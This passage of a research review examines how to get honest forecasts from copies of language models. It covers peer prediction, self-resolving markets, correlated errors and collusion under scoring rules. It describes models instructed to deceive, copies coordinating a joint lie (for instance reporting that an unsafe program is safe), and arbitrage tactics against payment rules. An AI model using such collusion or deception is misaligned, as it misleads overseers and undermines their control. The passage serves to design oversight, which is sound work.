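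Their explanation is that a capable expert can often work out the answer alone, so it gains little from the source. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so it predicts much better after an honest answer and much worse after a deceptive one.

The trend was less regular when the researchers compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when both copies were 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, but on only 54% when they were the same size as the expert. Those results fit the explanation, but others did not. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert, the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on only 44% of questions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert, the honest copy of an equally large Mistral model scored higher on 77%. A principal would need to test an expert on questions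 with known answers before relying on it, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

Detecting deception isn't the same as detecting errors. In another test, the researchers measured the correlation between scores and correct answers for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
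| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously, but comparing them is still useful. Peer prediction did better with small experts, but with the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The best judge did better than the best peer prediction expert. A principal with a trustworthy judge of similar ability to the participants should probably use the judge, which also takes less computing time.

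### Subjects where the scores fail

Peer prediction worked much better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy and found correlations of 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics. In the humanities the correlation was only 0.02. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

They suggest that models' priors may disagree more outside science and mathematics, which would make deception harder to detect there. Shared misconceptions could also make it harder. In a mathematics problem, a correct derivation can help the expert predict the steps in another model's answer, while an incorrect one is less likely to help because there are many ways to go wrong. But if most models get a trivia question wrong in the same way, the popular mistake may predict another model's answer better than the truth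 does. The results don't separate these explanations, but either would be a problem for a principal asking about something that can't be checked.

### When half the participants are deceptive

A score that favours answers resembling the majority's would appear to detect lies whenever most participants are honest. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, instructing one, two or three of them to deceive.

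With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, honest participants scored higher than deceptive ones when only one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Training on the scores in the latter cases would teach models to deceive.

With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants still scored higher than deceptive ones when half the group was deceptive. When three of the four were deceptive, the results varied by subject. If a single participant switched from honesty to deception, its score generally fell, however many of the others were deceptive.

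Only this last comparison matters for an equilibrium, because it measures what a single participant can gain by lying. But the principal sees just the actual scores, which a deceptive majority can make misleading even if each member would do better by being honest.

Other tests make it less likely that the method only rewards similarity. The method still worked with participants from three different model families, and with a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback. But the deceptive participants in the four-copy test each wrote their own false answers. If they had agreed on the same lie, their answers would have predicted each other better.

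### Markets that settle on a later report

Peer prediction can also replace the outcome in a market. In Srinivasan and colleagues' design, participants set a shared price one at a time, as under a market scoring rule. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else's payment uses the final report in place of the outcome.

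If the final report is *r*, a participant who moved the price from *q*₀ to *q* receives

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

This is the LMSR payment with *b* set to 1, except that each "yes" share pays *r* instead of 1 or 0. In the earlier LMSR example, where *b* was 100, a model spent 51.1 on 84.7 "yes" shares to raise the price from 0.5 to 0.7. If *r*, the final report, is 0.84, those shares pay about 71, so the model gains about 20.

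The final participant can stand in for the truth because it has seen every earlier report and has its own evidence. If everyone is honest, a participant's best guess about what a better-informed participant will believe is its own current belief, so it should report that belief.

But a participant might gain by misleading the final participant. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the price starts at 0.5, and the first participant's evidence should move it to 0.49 or, rarely, to 0.99. The second participant has almost no other information. If the first honestly reports 0.49, the second agrees and the first gets a log score of −0.69. If the first falsely reports 0.99, the second believes it and the first gets about −0.06, because two confident reports that agree score better than two uncertain ones.

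The remedy is to have enough independent evidence arrive between a participant's report and the final one. Each new piece reduces the effect of an early lie on the final report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough later participants, a participant does strictly best by reporting honestly when the others do. If each participant has a separate test result that is right 70% of the time, their formula requires six later participants. The last few participants get a flat fee because too little evidence follows their reports.

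The proof assumes that participants share a common prior and that their evidence is independent conditional on the truth. If six copies of a model had all read the same test result, the reports after the first would add no information. A principal with trusted participants can place them at the end of the market, so that everyone before them has a reliable final report to predict.

Dishonest equilibria remain, but some pay badly. If everyone repeats the current price, nobody improves on it and the payments are zero. But if the principal instead paid each participant according to the report made a fixed, even number of steps later, participants could alternate between reporting 0 and 1. Each report would then disagree completely with the previous one and agree completely with the one used to determine its payment, so in theory each participant would earn an infinite amount.

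### A market for evidence

*Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) proposes a self-resolving market that produces arguments as well as a price. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and can post in a public chat. When trading stops, a random draw decides which side wins, with the final price as the probability of "yes". The organisers can give out real rewards in proportion to the play money people end up with. They ask participants to trade as if the truth would decide the result, and to publish their evidence.

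Suppose exactly one of three equally likely explanations for a result is true. One expert has privately ruled out the second explanation, and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a probability of 0.5. If they share only this probability, neither can tell whether the other has ruled out the same alternative, and the group may stay at 0.5. If they publish their evidence, everyone can see that the first explanation is true.

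The market gives them a reason to publish. The first expert can buy "yes" contracts at 33 cents, then post the evidence. Once the others read it, the price should rise to 50 cents. The expert can't afford to hold the price there alone, so the profit depends on convincing the others.

Publishing evidence also means that traders don't have to infer it from prices, which Galanis's AI traders found difficult. Osipov and Osipov cite a laboratory experiment in which participants had to work out the order in which three genes activated each other. When participants could learn each other's information only from prices, the market failed to combine it in half the cases. When all the information was public, the final price was right every time.

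The random draw depends only on the final price, so nothing outside the market ties the result to the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares similar markets to a bubble with no fundamental value. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but this isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the replication results to determine their payments.

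Osipov and Osipov answer that traders who expect everyone else to trade honestly will do best by trading honestly too. That makes honest trading an equilibrium, but if all traders expected the price to go to 1 regardless of the evidence, buying "yes" would be just as sensible.

Their main argument also assumes that participants can verify genuine evidence and that false evidence persuades nobody. These are strong assumptions for a market of language models. Qiu and colleagues instructed deceptive participants to write false but extremely convincing answers, and a trader who could write such answers in the chat would profit from the price movement just as an honest trader would.

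## Shared errors among copies of one model

Suppose ten copies of a model review the same program and all overlook the same bug. Each reports a 0.10 probability of a bug, although a careful reviewer would say 0.90. The copies haven't communicated and aren't trying to mislead anyone, so this is shared error, not collusion.

Pooling the copies' answers doesn't fix the mistake. The average report is still 0.10. In a market with a market scoring rule, the first copy moves the price to 0.10 and the other nine leave it there. If the copies are the only Kelly bettors in a market, the price is also 0.10, no matter how much money each copy has. Peer prediction can even reward the mistake, because the copies' answers predict each other well.

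### The effective number of forecasters

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose *N* forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then one forecaster's variance multiplied by (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. With independent errors, it would be one forecaster's variance divided by the number of forecasters. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

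*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

For ten agents with a correlation of 0.70, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Error correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

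The formula comes from survey sampling and measures independence rather than accuracy. Ten agents that answer at random count as ten forecasters, while ten copies that always agree count as one, even if they are nearly always right.

### Markets made of copies

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation in LMSR markets whose traders were all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each market offered one correct and one incorrect answer. Traders started with $100 each and traded one at a time for three rounds, seeing the current price before each trade. Their balances carried over from one question to the next across 50 questions.

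The errors of honest agents had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Larger markets were no more accurate than a single agent:

| Agents | Accuracy | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

In Begin and colleagues' main comparison, a market of ten honest agents was 67.6% accurate and a single agent was 70.2% accurate. The market's margin of error was 5.2 percentage points, so this gap does not show that trading reduced accuracy. The paper also gives 67.6% as the result for nine honest agents and one dishonest one, so it is unclear which group the figure describes. There is stronger evidence that the market did not improve on a single agent. If ten agents were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority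 vote would be right about 90% of the time.

Some of the correlation may come from the market, because all the agents saw the price before answering. In separate runs of single agents, the correlation between copies of the same model was 0.59 for Llama, 0.61 for Qwen2.5, 0.68 for GLM-4 and 0.83 for Mistral. The average was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for pairs of different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

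The trading rule also differed from the one an LMSR rewards. An agent bet only if its confidence was above the price, and it spent a share of its wealth equal to the gap. An agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.95 would spend $45 at a price of 0.50, which moves the price only to 0.68. Later copies with the same confidence would keep pushing the price up without any new evidence. Most agents stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not they were right, so the final price was a poor indicator of how likely an answer was to be correct.

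These results cover small models and questions with two possible answers. TruthfulQA may also exaggerate the correlation because its questions target mistakes that many models learn from the same sources.

### The effect of preference training

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers that people or a scoring model prefer. They compared models before and after this step:

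| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

This is good evidence that preference training raises the correlation, since it compares versions of the same model. The Tulu results are more reliable because Princeton's model was close to guessing before training, and random guesses are uncorrelated.

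The higher correlation between copies' errors after preference training is weak evidence that the training makes a group of copies worse. When copies answer the same question separately, the correlation between their errors mostly reflects how consistently the model gives the same answer. A model that never changes its answer has a correlation of 1 with its copies, whatever its accuracy. Preference training may have removed random variation without adding mistakes, and the larger Tulu model became 10 percentage points more accurate. To find out whether the higher correlation is harmful, researchers would need to compare whole markets of copies made before and after the training.

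### Markets and debates with dishonest agents

Begin and colleagues also replaced some of the honest agents with agents instructed to work out the truth and bet against it. For comparison, they had similar groups debate each question, with agents reading each other's reasoning before giving a final answer.

| Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
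| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at least half the agents were honest but worse when most were dishonest, probably because misleading arguments persuaded the honest agents. Agents in the market saw only a price, not each other's arguments.

The market may have held up partly because the small Llama model behind the adversaries often failed to follow the instruction to bet against its own answer. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reliably bets against its own answer should back the wrong answer 70% of the time. Nine such agents should have pulled the market's accuracy well below 50%, but it stayed near 60%.

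In another test, a program stopped dishonest agents from betting whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65. This blocked almost half of their trades. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with two honest agents and from 58.4% to 75.2% with one. Begin and colleagues argue that a market can deter manipulation because overturning a confident price is expensive. But the program used the true answer to block trades automatically, so the test doesn't show that a dishonest agent would choose not to bet.

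### Errors shared by different models

Errors are correlated even across different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often pairs of models agreed on questions both got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most right answers anyway. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

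Panels of models that judge other models' work have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Methods that gave better judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors.

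Correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two perfect forecasters of a fair coin would both say 0.5 and have identical errors, although neither made a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. By the formula above, the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, but the shared outcomes may account for part of the correlation. A clearer sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

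The Polymarket forecasts that Li and colleagues collected have the same limitation, but they allow a comparison between older and more recent events. The average correlation between models' squared errors was 0.42 on older events and 0.62 on events after the Claude models' training data ended. The models' errors were therefore more correlated on the kind of question for which a principal needs a forecast.

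### Failures that average correlations miss

Agents in a group can often all be wrong together even when the correlations between pairs are low. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong 12.5% of the time. But if the number of wrong agents is always odd, with each possible pattern equally likely, they are all wrong 25% of the time. If the number is always even, they are never all wrong. The formula gives an effective number of 3 in all three cases.

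Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. A principal who picks answers from such a group, by voting or any other method, can't be right on those problems.

Better models make fewer errors, but a larger fraction of their errors are shared across copies. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints, and models had to infer the convention from a transcript of the opening rounds. When the transcript contained evidence of the convention, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude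 Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that three copies were all wrong differed much less, at 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

Beaumaster and Schrater define the effective number of a group of copies as the number of independent observers, each as accurate as one copy, who would all be wrong as often as the copies all are. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. The stronger model made fewer errors that varied from copy to copy, so most of its remaining errors were blind spots that the copies shared. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three copies in the sample did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

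Agreement between copies of a strong model adds little evidence that the answer is right beyond what a single copy provides. Running one more copy is a good way to catch random errors, but not errors that the copies share.

### Ways to reduce shared error

Begin and colleagues tried three ways of making their ten agents less alike. Giving them different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable change in accuracy. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered it to 0.45, but accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.0%. A low correlation isn't enough, since adding noise makes errors less alike without adding information. Mixing models lowered the correlation the most, to 0.40.

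Even so, choosing a different model can matter less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, note that if two models each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 20% and a correlation of 0.36, this is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, and lowering *p* to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%.

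Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using simple classifiers that label claims true or false from a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they must share an error. Like other consistency checks, this one misses cases where both models accept only the false claim.

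A different model helps most when it is also accurate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination had two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but replacing it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two gave similar forecasts. These differences are small, and the researchers chose the combination using the same questions on which they scored it.

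Discussion also tends to help mixed groups more than copies. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found that deliberation improved estimates from groups of different models but not from groups of copies. But copies can help each other on some tasks. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), three samples of GPT-OSS-120B judged the quality of reasoning, then deliberated. Their joint verdict scored 13 points higher than the best single sample, mostly because they caught more of the cases they were looking for. This is probably because copies can easily confirm a flaw in an argument once one of them points it out, but can't check a forecast that way.

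Giving copies different information should be the most direct remedy for shared errors, since copies with separate test results have separate reasons for their beliefs. There is little evidence on whether this works. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) split information about forecasting questions between copies and found no benefit from letting them discuss it. However, the information didn't improve forecasts even when a model saw all of it, so the copies had little of value to share.

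### Coordination without communication

The tendencies that produce shared errors could also help copies collude. To collude without communicating, copies would have to settle on the same false answer. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people solve this kind of problem. If two people win a prize only by naming the same number from 1 to 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100. These numbers are focal points, options that stand out to everyone.

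In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, players picked an option. In another, they scored only if a partner chose the same option. The table shows the chance that two players matched, divided by the chance if they had chosen at random. The Llama and Qwen rows each combine several models from one family.

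| Players | Amsterdam, just picking | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, just picking | Nottingham, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

When trying to match a partner, the models succeeded about as often as people or more often. But they matched almost as often when they had no reason to, while people matched much more often when they tried. Most of the models' success therefore came from shared habits rather than from reasoning about a partner. A principal who sees copies give the same wrong answer can't conclude from this alone that they are colluding, but could check by comparing how often they agree when their rewards depend on each other and when they don't. If the copies agree just as often in both cases, shared habits are the simpler explanation.

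Models did worse when the focal point depended on culture. Most people trying to match each other's choice among five times of the week picked Saturday night, while the models split between two options. When the prompt told the models to choose as people from Nottingham would, nearly all of them picked Saturday night, which shows that a small change in wording can create a focal point.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote a long explanation and then chose the first option on the list. This strategy worked poorly in the experiment because the researchers shuffled the options, but copies with identical prompts would match every time if they all chose the first option.

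In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), two copies of one model gave the same answer far more often than two people did. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies were told that they were playing with another instance of the same model. In most types of two-player game, they did better than standard game theory predicts for players who can't communicate. They were less successful when they had to choose different actions, which is harder for copies that reason alike, and coordination was much less reliable in larger teams. *More than Independent* (2026) notes that agreement is also weaker when models must settle on something very specific, such as one exact scheme for hiding messages.

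## Collusion among copies when outcomes can be checked

Copies might collude to raise their total reward, or to mislead the principal even if doing so lowers their reward. If the outcome later becomes known, a proper score penalizes a joint lie. But it also lets a coalition (a group that coordinates its reports or trades) earn more than its members would by reporting honestly.

### A certain gain from reporting the same number

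Suppose three copies have read different parts of a program and put the probability of a serious bug at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The principal gives each copy a separate Brier score. Before answering, the copies compare their beliefs and agree to report the same number. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, use these three beliefs to show that any common report from 0.546 to 0.637 leaves the group better off whatever happens:

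| Reports | Total Brier score if there is a bug | Total Brier score if there is no bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.620 | 1.220 |
| All 0.546 | 0.618 | 0.894 |
| All 0.6 | 0.480 | 1.080 |
| All 0.637 | 0.395 | 1.217 |

At 0.6, the average of the three beliefs, the total penalty falls by 0.14 in both cases. The copies can make this gain without knowing anything about the program, so it is a form of arbitrage. If they can share the reward afterwards, every copy can gain.

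The copies gain because squaring makes the total penalty smaller when the same total error is spread evenly among them. If there is no bug, the penalty for the copy that moves from 0.9 to 0.6 falls by 0.45, while the penalties for the two that move up to 0.6 rise by a total of 0.31. In general, reporting the average reduces the total penalty by the sum of the squared distances between the beliefs and their average, which here is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14.

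Simon French noticed this in the 1980s and showed that it happens under every concave scoring rule, meaning any rule under which the average of several reports always scores at least as well as those reports do on average. The Brier and log scores are both concave. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events has this problem, although the common report isn't always the plain average. Under the spherical score, for example, two forecasters who believe 0.1 and 0.4 are certain to raise their combined score if both report 0.275, but not if both report the plain average, 0.25.

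The members of a coalition may not know they belong to one. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts and pays each forecaster as if it had submitted their forecast unchanged. The portal instead submits the average forecast for everyone and keeps the difference between what it receives and what it pays out. A program that manages several copies of a model could do the same.

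Copies that agree have nothing to gain this way, because their average is what each already believes. The gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so two copies at 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as two copies at 0.4 and 0.6. Copies that have seen different evidence can therefore gain a lot, while copies with the same evidence can still gain a little because their reasoning varies at random. If their answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, each copy gains about 0.0025 from averaging.

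### What the principal loses and keeps

Collusion makes the principal pay more for less information. Three reports of 0.6 look like a consensus even though one copy has seen something alarming. The principal also can't tell which copy was most accurate, so it can't give that copy more weight next time.

The lost detail can substantially change the principal's estimate. Suppose the three copies started from a probability of 0.5 and their evidence was independent, given whether there is a bug. Multiplying the odds implied by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 gives 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. A principal who did the same with three reports of 0.6 would get 0.77, and one who simply accepted the apparent consensus would get 0.6.

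If the principal uses the Brier score and wants only the simple average of the reports, a coalition that reports its average belief doesn't harm the forecast. Chun and Shachter note that this also works with a weighted average, as long as the coalition uses the same weights. But the copies could report 0.55 or 0.63 instead and still be certain to gain, so the principal can't count on getting the exact average.

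Copies that share their evidence, rather than just their numbers, can do better still. If the right combined probability is 0.86, the expected total Brier score is 0.71 for the three honest reports, 0.57 for three reports of 0.6, and 0.37 for three reports of 0.86. The principal should welcome this cooperation because it produces a better forecast. Averaging appeals to a coalition mainly because the gain is certain and doesn't require trusting anyone's evidence.

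### Keeping the copies apart

The easiest remedy is to stop the copies from communicating before they answer. Under separate Brier scores, each copy's score depends only on its own report. A copy that doesn't know what the others believe therefore does best by reporting its own belief, even if training rewards the copies for their total score.

A principal with full control over the copies can usually arrange this. When the copies belong to different users, or need to discuss their work, the principal has to change the payments instead.

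### Payments that rule out a certain gain

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper mechanism could prevent this arbitrage. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, came close. With *n* forecasters, let *T* be the sum of their reports minus *n*/2, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports *r* receives

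*T*^*k* + *k*(*x* − *r*)*T*^(*k* − 1),

where *k* is a large even number. For a forecaster acting alone, this is a strictly proper score. For a coalition, the total payment depends only on the sum of its members' reports. Raising that sum increases the total if the event happens and reduces it if the event doesn't, so no change can pay in both cases.

The guarantee holds only if the principal keeps reports away from 0 and 1. Even with reports restricted to between 0.1 and 0.9, having five forecasters requires *k* to be above 35, and payments can run into the trillions of dollars. Scaling the payments down would leave forecasters with almost nothing at stake whenever their average report was close to 0.5.

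Freeman and colleagues also propose simpler rules with weaker incentives. One pays a dollar if the report is on the right side of 0.5. This rule prevents arbitrage but, like a bet with a fixed stake, doesn't reward reporting the exact probability. They also prove that if every forecaster is scored by the same rule and only on its own report, a rule that prevents arbitrage can offer at most two different bets.

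Another of their rules pays everyone the score of the median report. A coalition can gain only by moving the median, and under a strictly proper score any such move lowers the payment for at least one outcome. An individual never does worse by reporting honestly, and does strictly better when their report is the median. But if ten of eleven copies report 0.3, the eleventh can't change the median, so its payment is the same whatever it reports. The rule also pays accurate and inaccurate forecasters the same amount. Adding a small share of the median payment to the two-bet rule partly fixes this by paying more to forecasters on the right side of the threshold.

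Neyman and Roughgarden found a strictly proper rule that prevents arbitrage for coalitions of every size, with no limits on the reports. They use a quadratic score equal to 1 minus twice the Brier score. Each of *n* forecasters receives

own score − (*n* − 1)² × score of the others' average report + α × the others' average probability for what happened.

For a yes-or-no event, the constant α must be negative or at least 4(*n* − 1)². Only the "own score" part depends on the forecaster's own report, so a forecaster acting alone still does strictly best by reporting honestly. The other two parts make a coalition's total depend only on the sum of its reports, as in Freeman and colleagues' rule, and ensure that changing the sum lowers the total for one of the outcomes.

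### Gains that are only expected

A rule that prevents colluding forecasters from guaranteeing themselves a gain can still offer them a gamble with good odds, as Neyman and Roughgarden point out about their own rule. If three forecasters all believe an event has a probability of 0.5 but all report that it is certain to happen, each expects to receive 1.5 more than by reporting honestly.

Identical copies are well placed to exploit this. Suppose three copies believe 0.3 and all report 0.7, with α just below zero. Each copy's own score falls by 0.32 on average. The rule also subtracts four times the score of the other two copies' average report, and that score falls by 0.32 too. Each copy therefore expects to gain about 0.96 when all three lie. Under separate Brier scores, each would expect to lose 0.32 from the same lie.

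Freeman and colleagues' rule for limited reports has a similar flaw. With five copies, a shared belief of 0.3 and *k* equal to 36, each copy expects a payment of 1 if all five report honestly and about 10.7 if all five report 0.28. Both rules solve a problem that doesn't arise among identical copies, and they give the copies a new reason to lie.

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) tries to remove expected gains too. After collecting the reports, the principal pairs forecasters at random and pays each one its own score minus its partner's. Because each pair's payments add up to zero, a coalition that includes everyone can't raise its total.

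Edwards claims that no smaller coalition can gain either, but the proof fails when members with different beliefs face outsiders. Suppose the three copies that believe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 are in a group of six. Each has a three-in-five chance of being paired with an outsider. If all three report 0.6 instead, their total Brier score improves by 0.14. Averaged over the possible pairings, they keep three-fifths of that improvement, or 0.084, whatever the outcome, and the outsiders lose the same amount. Chun and Shachter had already proved a similar result for payments that subtract the whole group's average score. Under those payments, the coalition's expected gain is largest when it controls half the total stakes.

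Random pairing also fails to penalize a lie if every participant is a copy with the same belief and they all tell the same lie. If they all report 0.7 instead of 0.3, every payment is still zero. Edwards replies that any one forecaster could then profit by telling the truth. This incentive may not stop copies that reason identically, as with Hudson's zero-sum payments.

The payments compare as follows when copies can coordinate:

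| Payment | Can copies that disagree gain whatever the outcome? | What if all participants are copies with the same belief and lie together? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Brier scores | Yes | They lose |
| Freeman and colleagues' rule for limited reports | No | They can gain on average |
| Freeman and colleagues' median rule | No | They lose |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule | No | They can gain on average |
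| Edwards's random pairs | On average over pairings, if outsiders take part | They lose nothing |

Separate Brier scores are the better choice for copies with the same information. Good rewards are harder to design for copies that have different information and can talk to each other. The median rule is the safest of these options for such copies, but it gives most of them only a weak reason to be careful.

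### Coalitions in market scoring rules

Adding consecutive payments under a market scoring rule cancels the scores of the intermediate prices. A coalition whose members trade consecutively therefore receives the score of its last price minus the score of the price it started from.

This makes pooling information profitable. Suppose two copies run separate tests that are each right 70% of the time, and both tests indicate a bug. The market is an LMSR with *b* equal to 100, and the price starts at 0.5. If the copies compare results and move the price to 0.84, they expect a combined gain of 26.2. If the second copy ignores the first copy's evidence and leaves the price at 0.7, they expect only 20.5.

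The coalition's interest then matches the principal's, because both want the final price to equal the best combined estimate.

The coalition receives the same total payment whether it moves the price directly to 0.84 or first to 0.10 and then to 0.84. The principal therefore cannot reliably infer what each copy believed from the intermediate prices, and has to ask for those beliefs separately if it wants them.

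An outsider who trades between the copies changes the incentives. Suppose one copy believes 0.2 and another believes 0.8, and an outsider moves the price back to 0.5 after the first copy's trade. If both copies trade on their own beliefs:

| | Gain if "yes" | Gain if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| First copy moves the price from 0.5 to 0.2 | −91.6 | +47.0 |
| Second copy moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
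| Coalition's total | −44.6 | −44.6 |

Each copy expects a profit from its own trade, but the copies are betting against each other through the outsider and are certain to lose 44.6 between them. They would do better to leave the price at 0.5. Doing so would hide a strong disagreement that the principal would probably want to know about.

Chun and Shachter prove that this works with any strictly proper rule that allows arbitrage from joint reports, provided outsiders trade before each coalition member and ignore the coalition's prices. They acknowledge that these conditions are strong, since real traders usually learn from prices. But if an outsider does learn from them, the coalition can profit in another way, by misleading the outsider with one copy's trade and correcting the error with another's, just as a single trader with two turns can bluff.

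A principal can avoid both problems by giving each copy only one turn and having all the copies trade consecutively. Outsiders can trade before or after the whole group.

### The cost of a joint lie

A coalition that wants to mislead the principal will accept a lower reward if it values the deception more than the reward it loses. Suppose all the copies assign probability 0.3 to the claim that a program is safe to release, but they want the principal to release it, so they all report 0.7.

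Under separate Brier scores, the lie raises each copy's expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.37, so ten copies lose 1.6 in total. If the principal averages the reports, most of the copies must also join in for the lie to work. With one liar among ten copies, the average rises only from 0.30 to 0.34, and the principal can see that one report is different.

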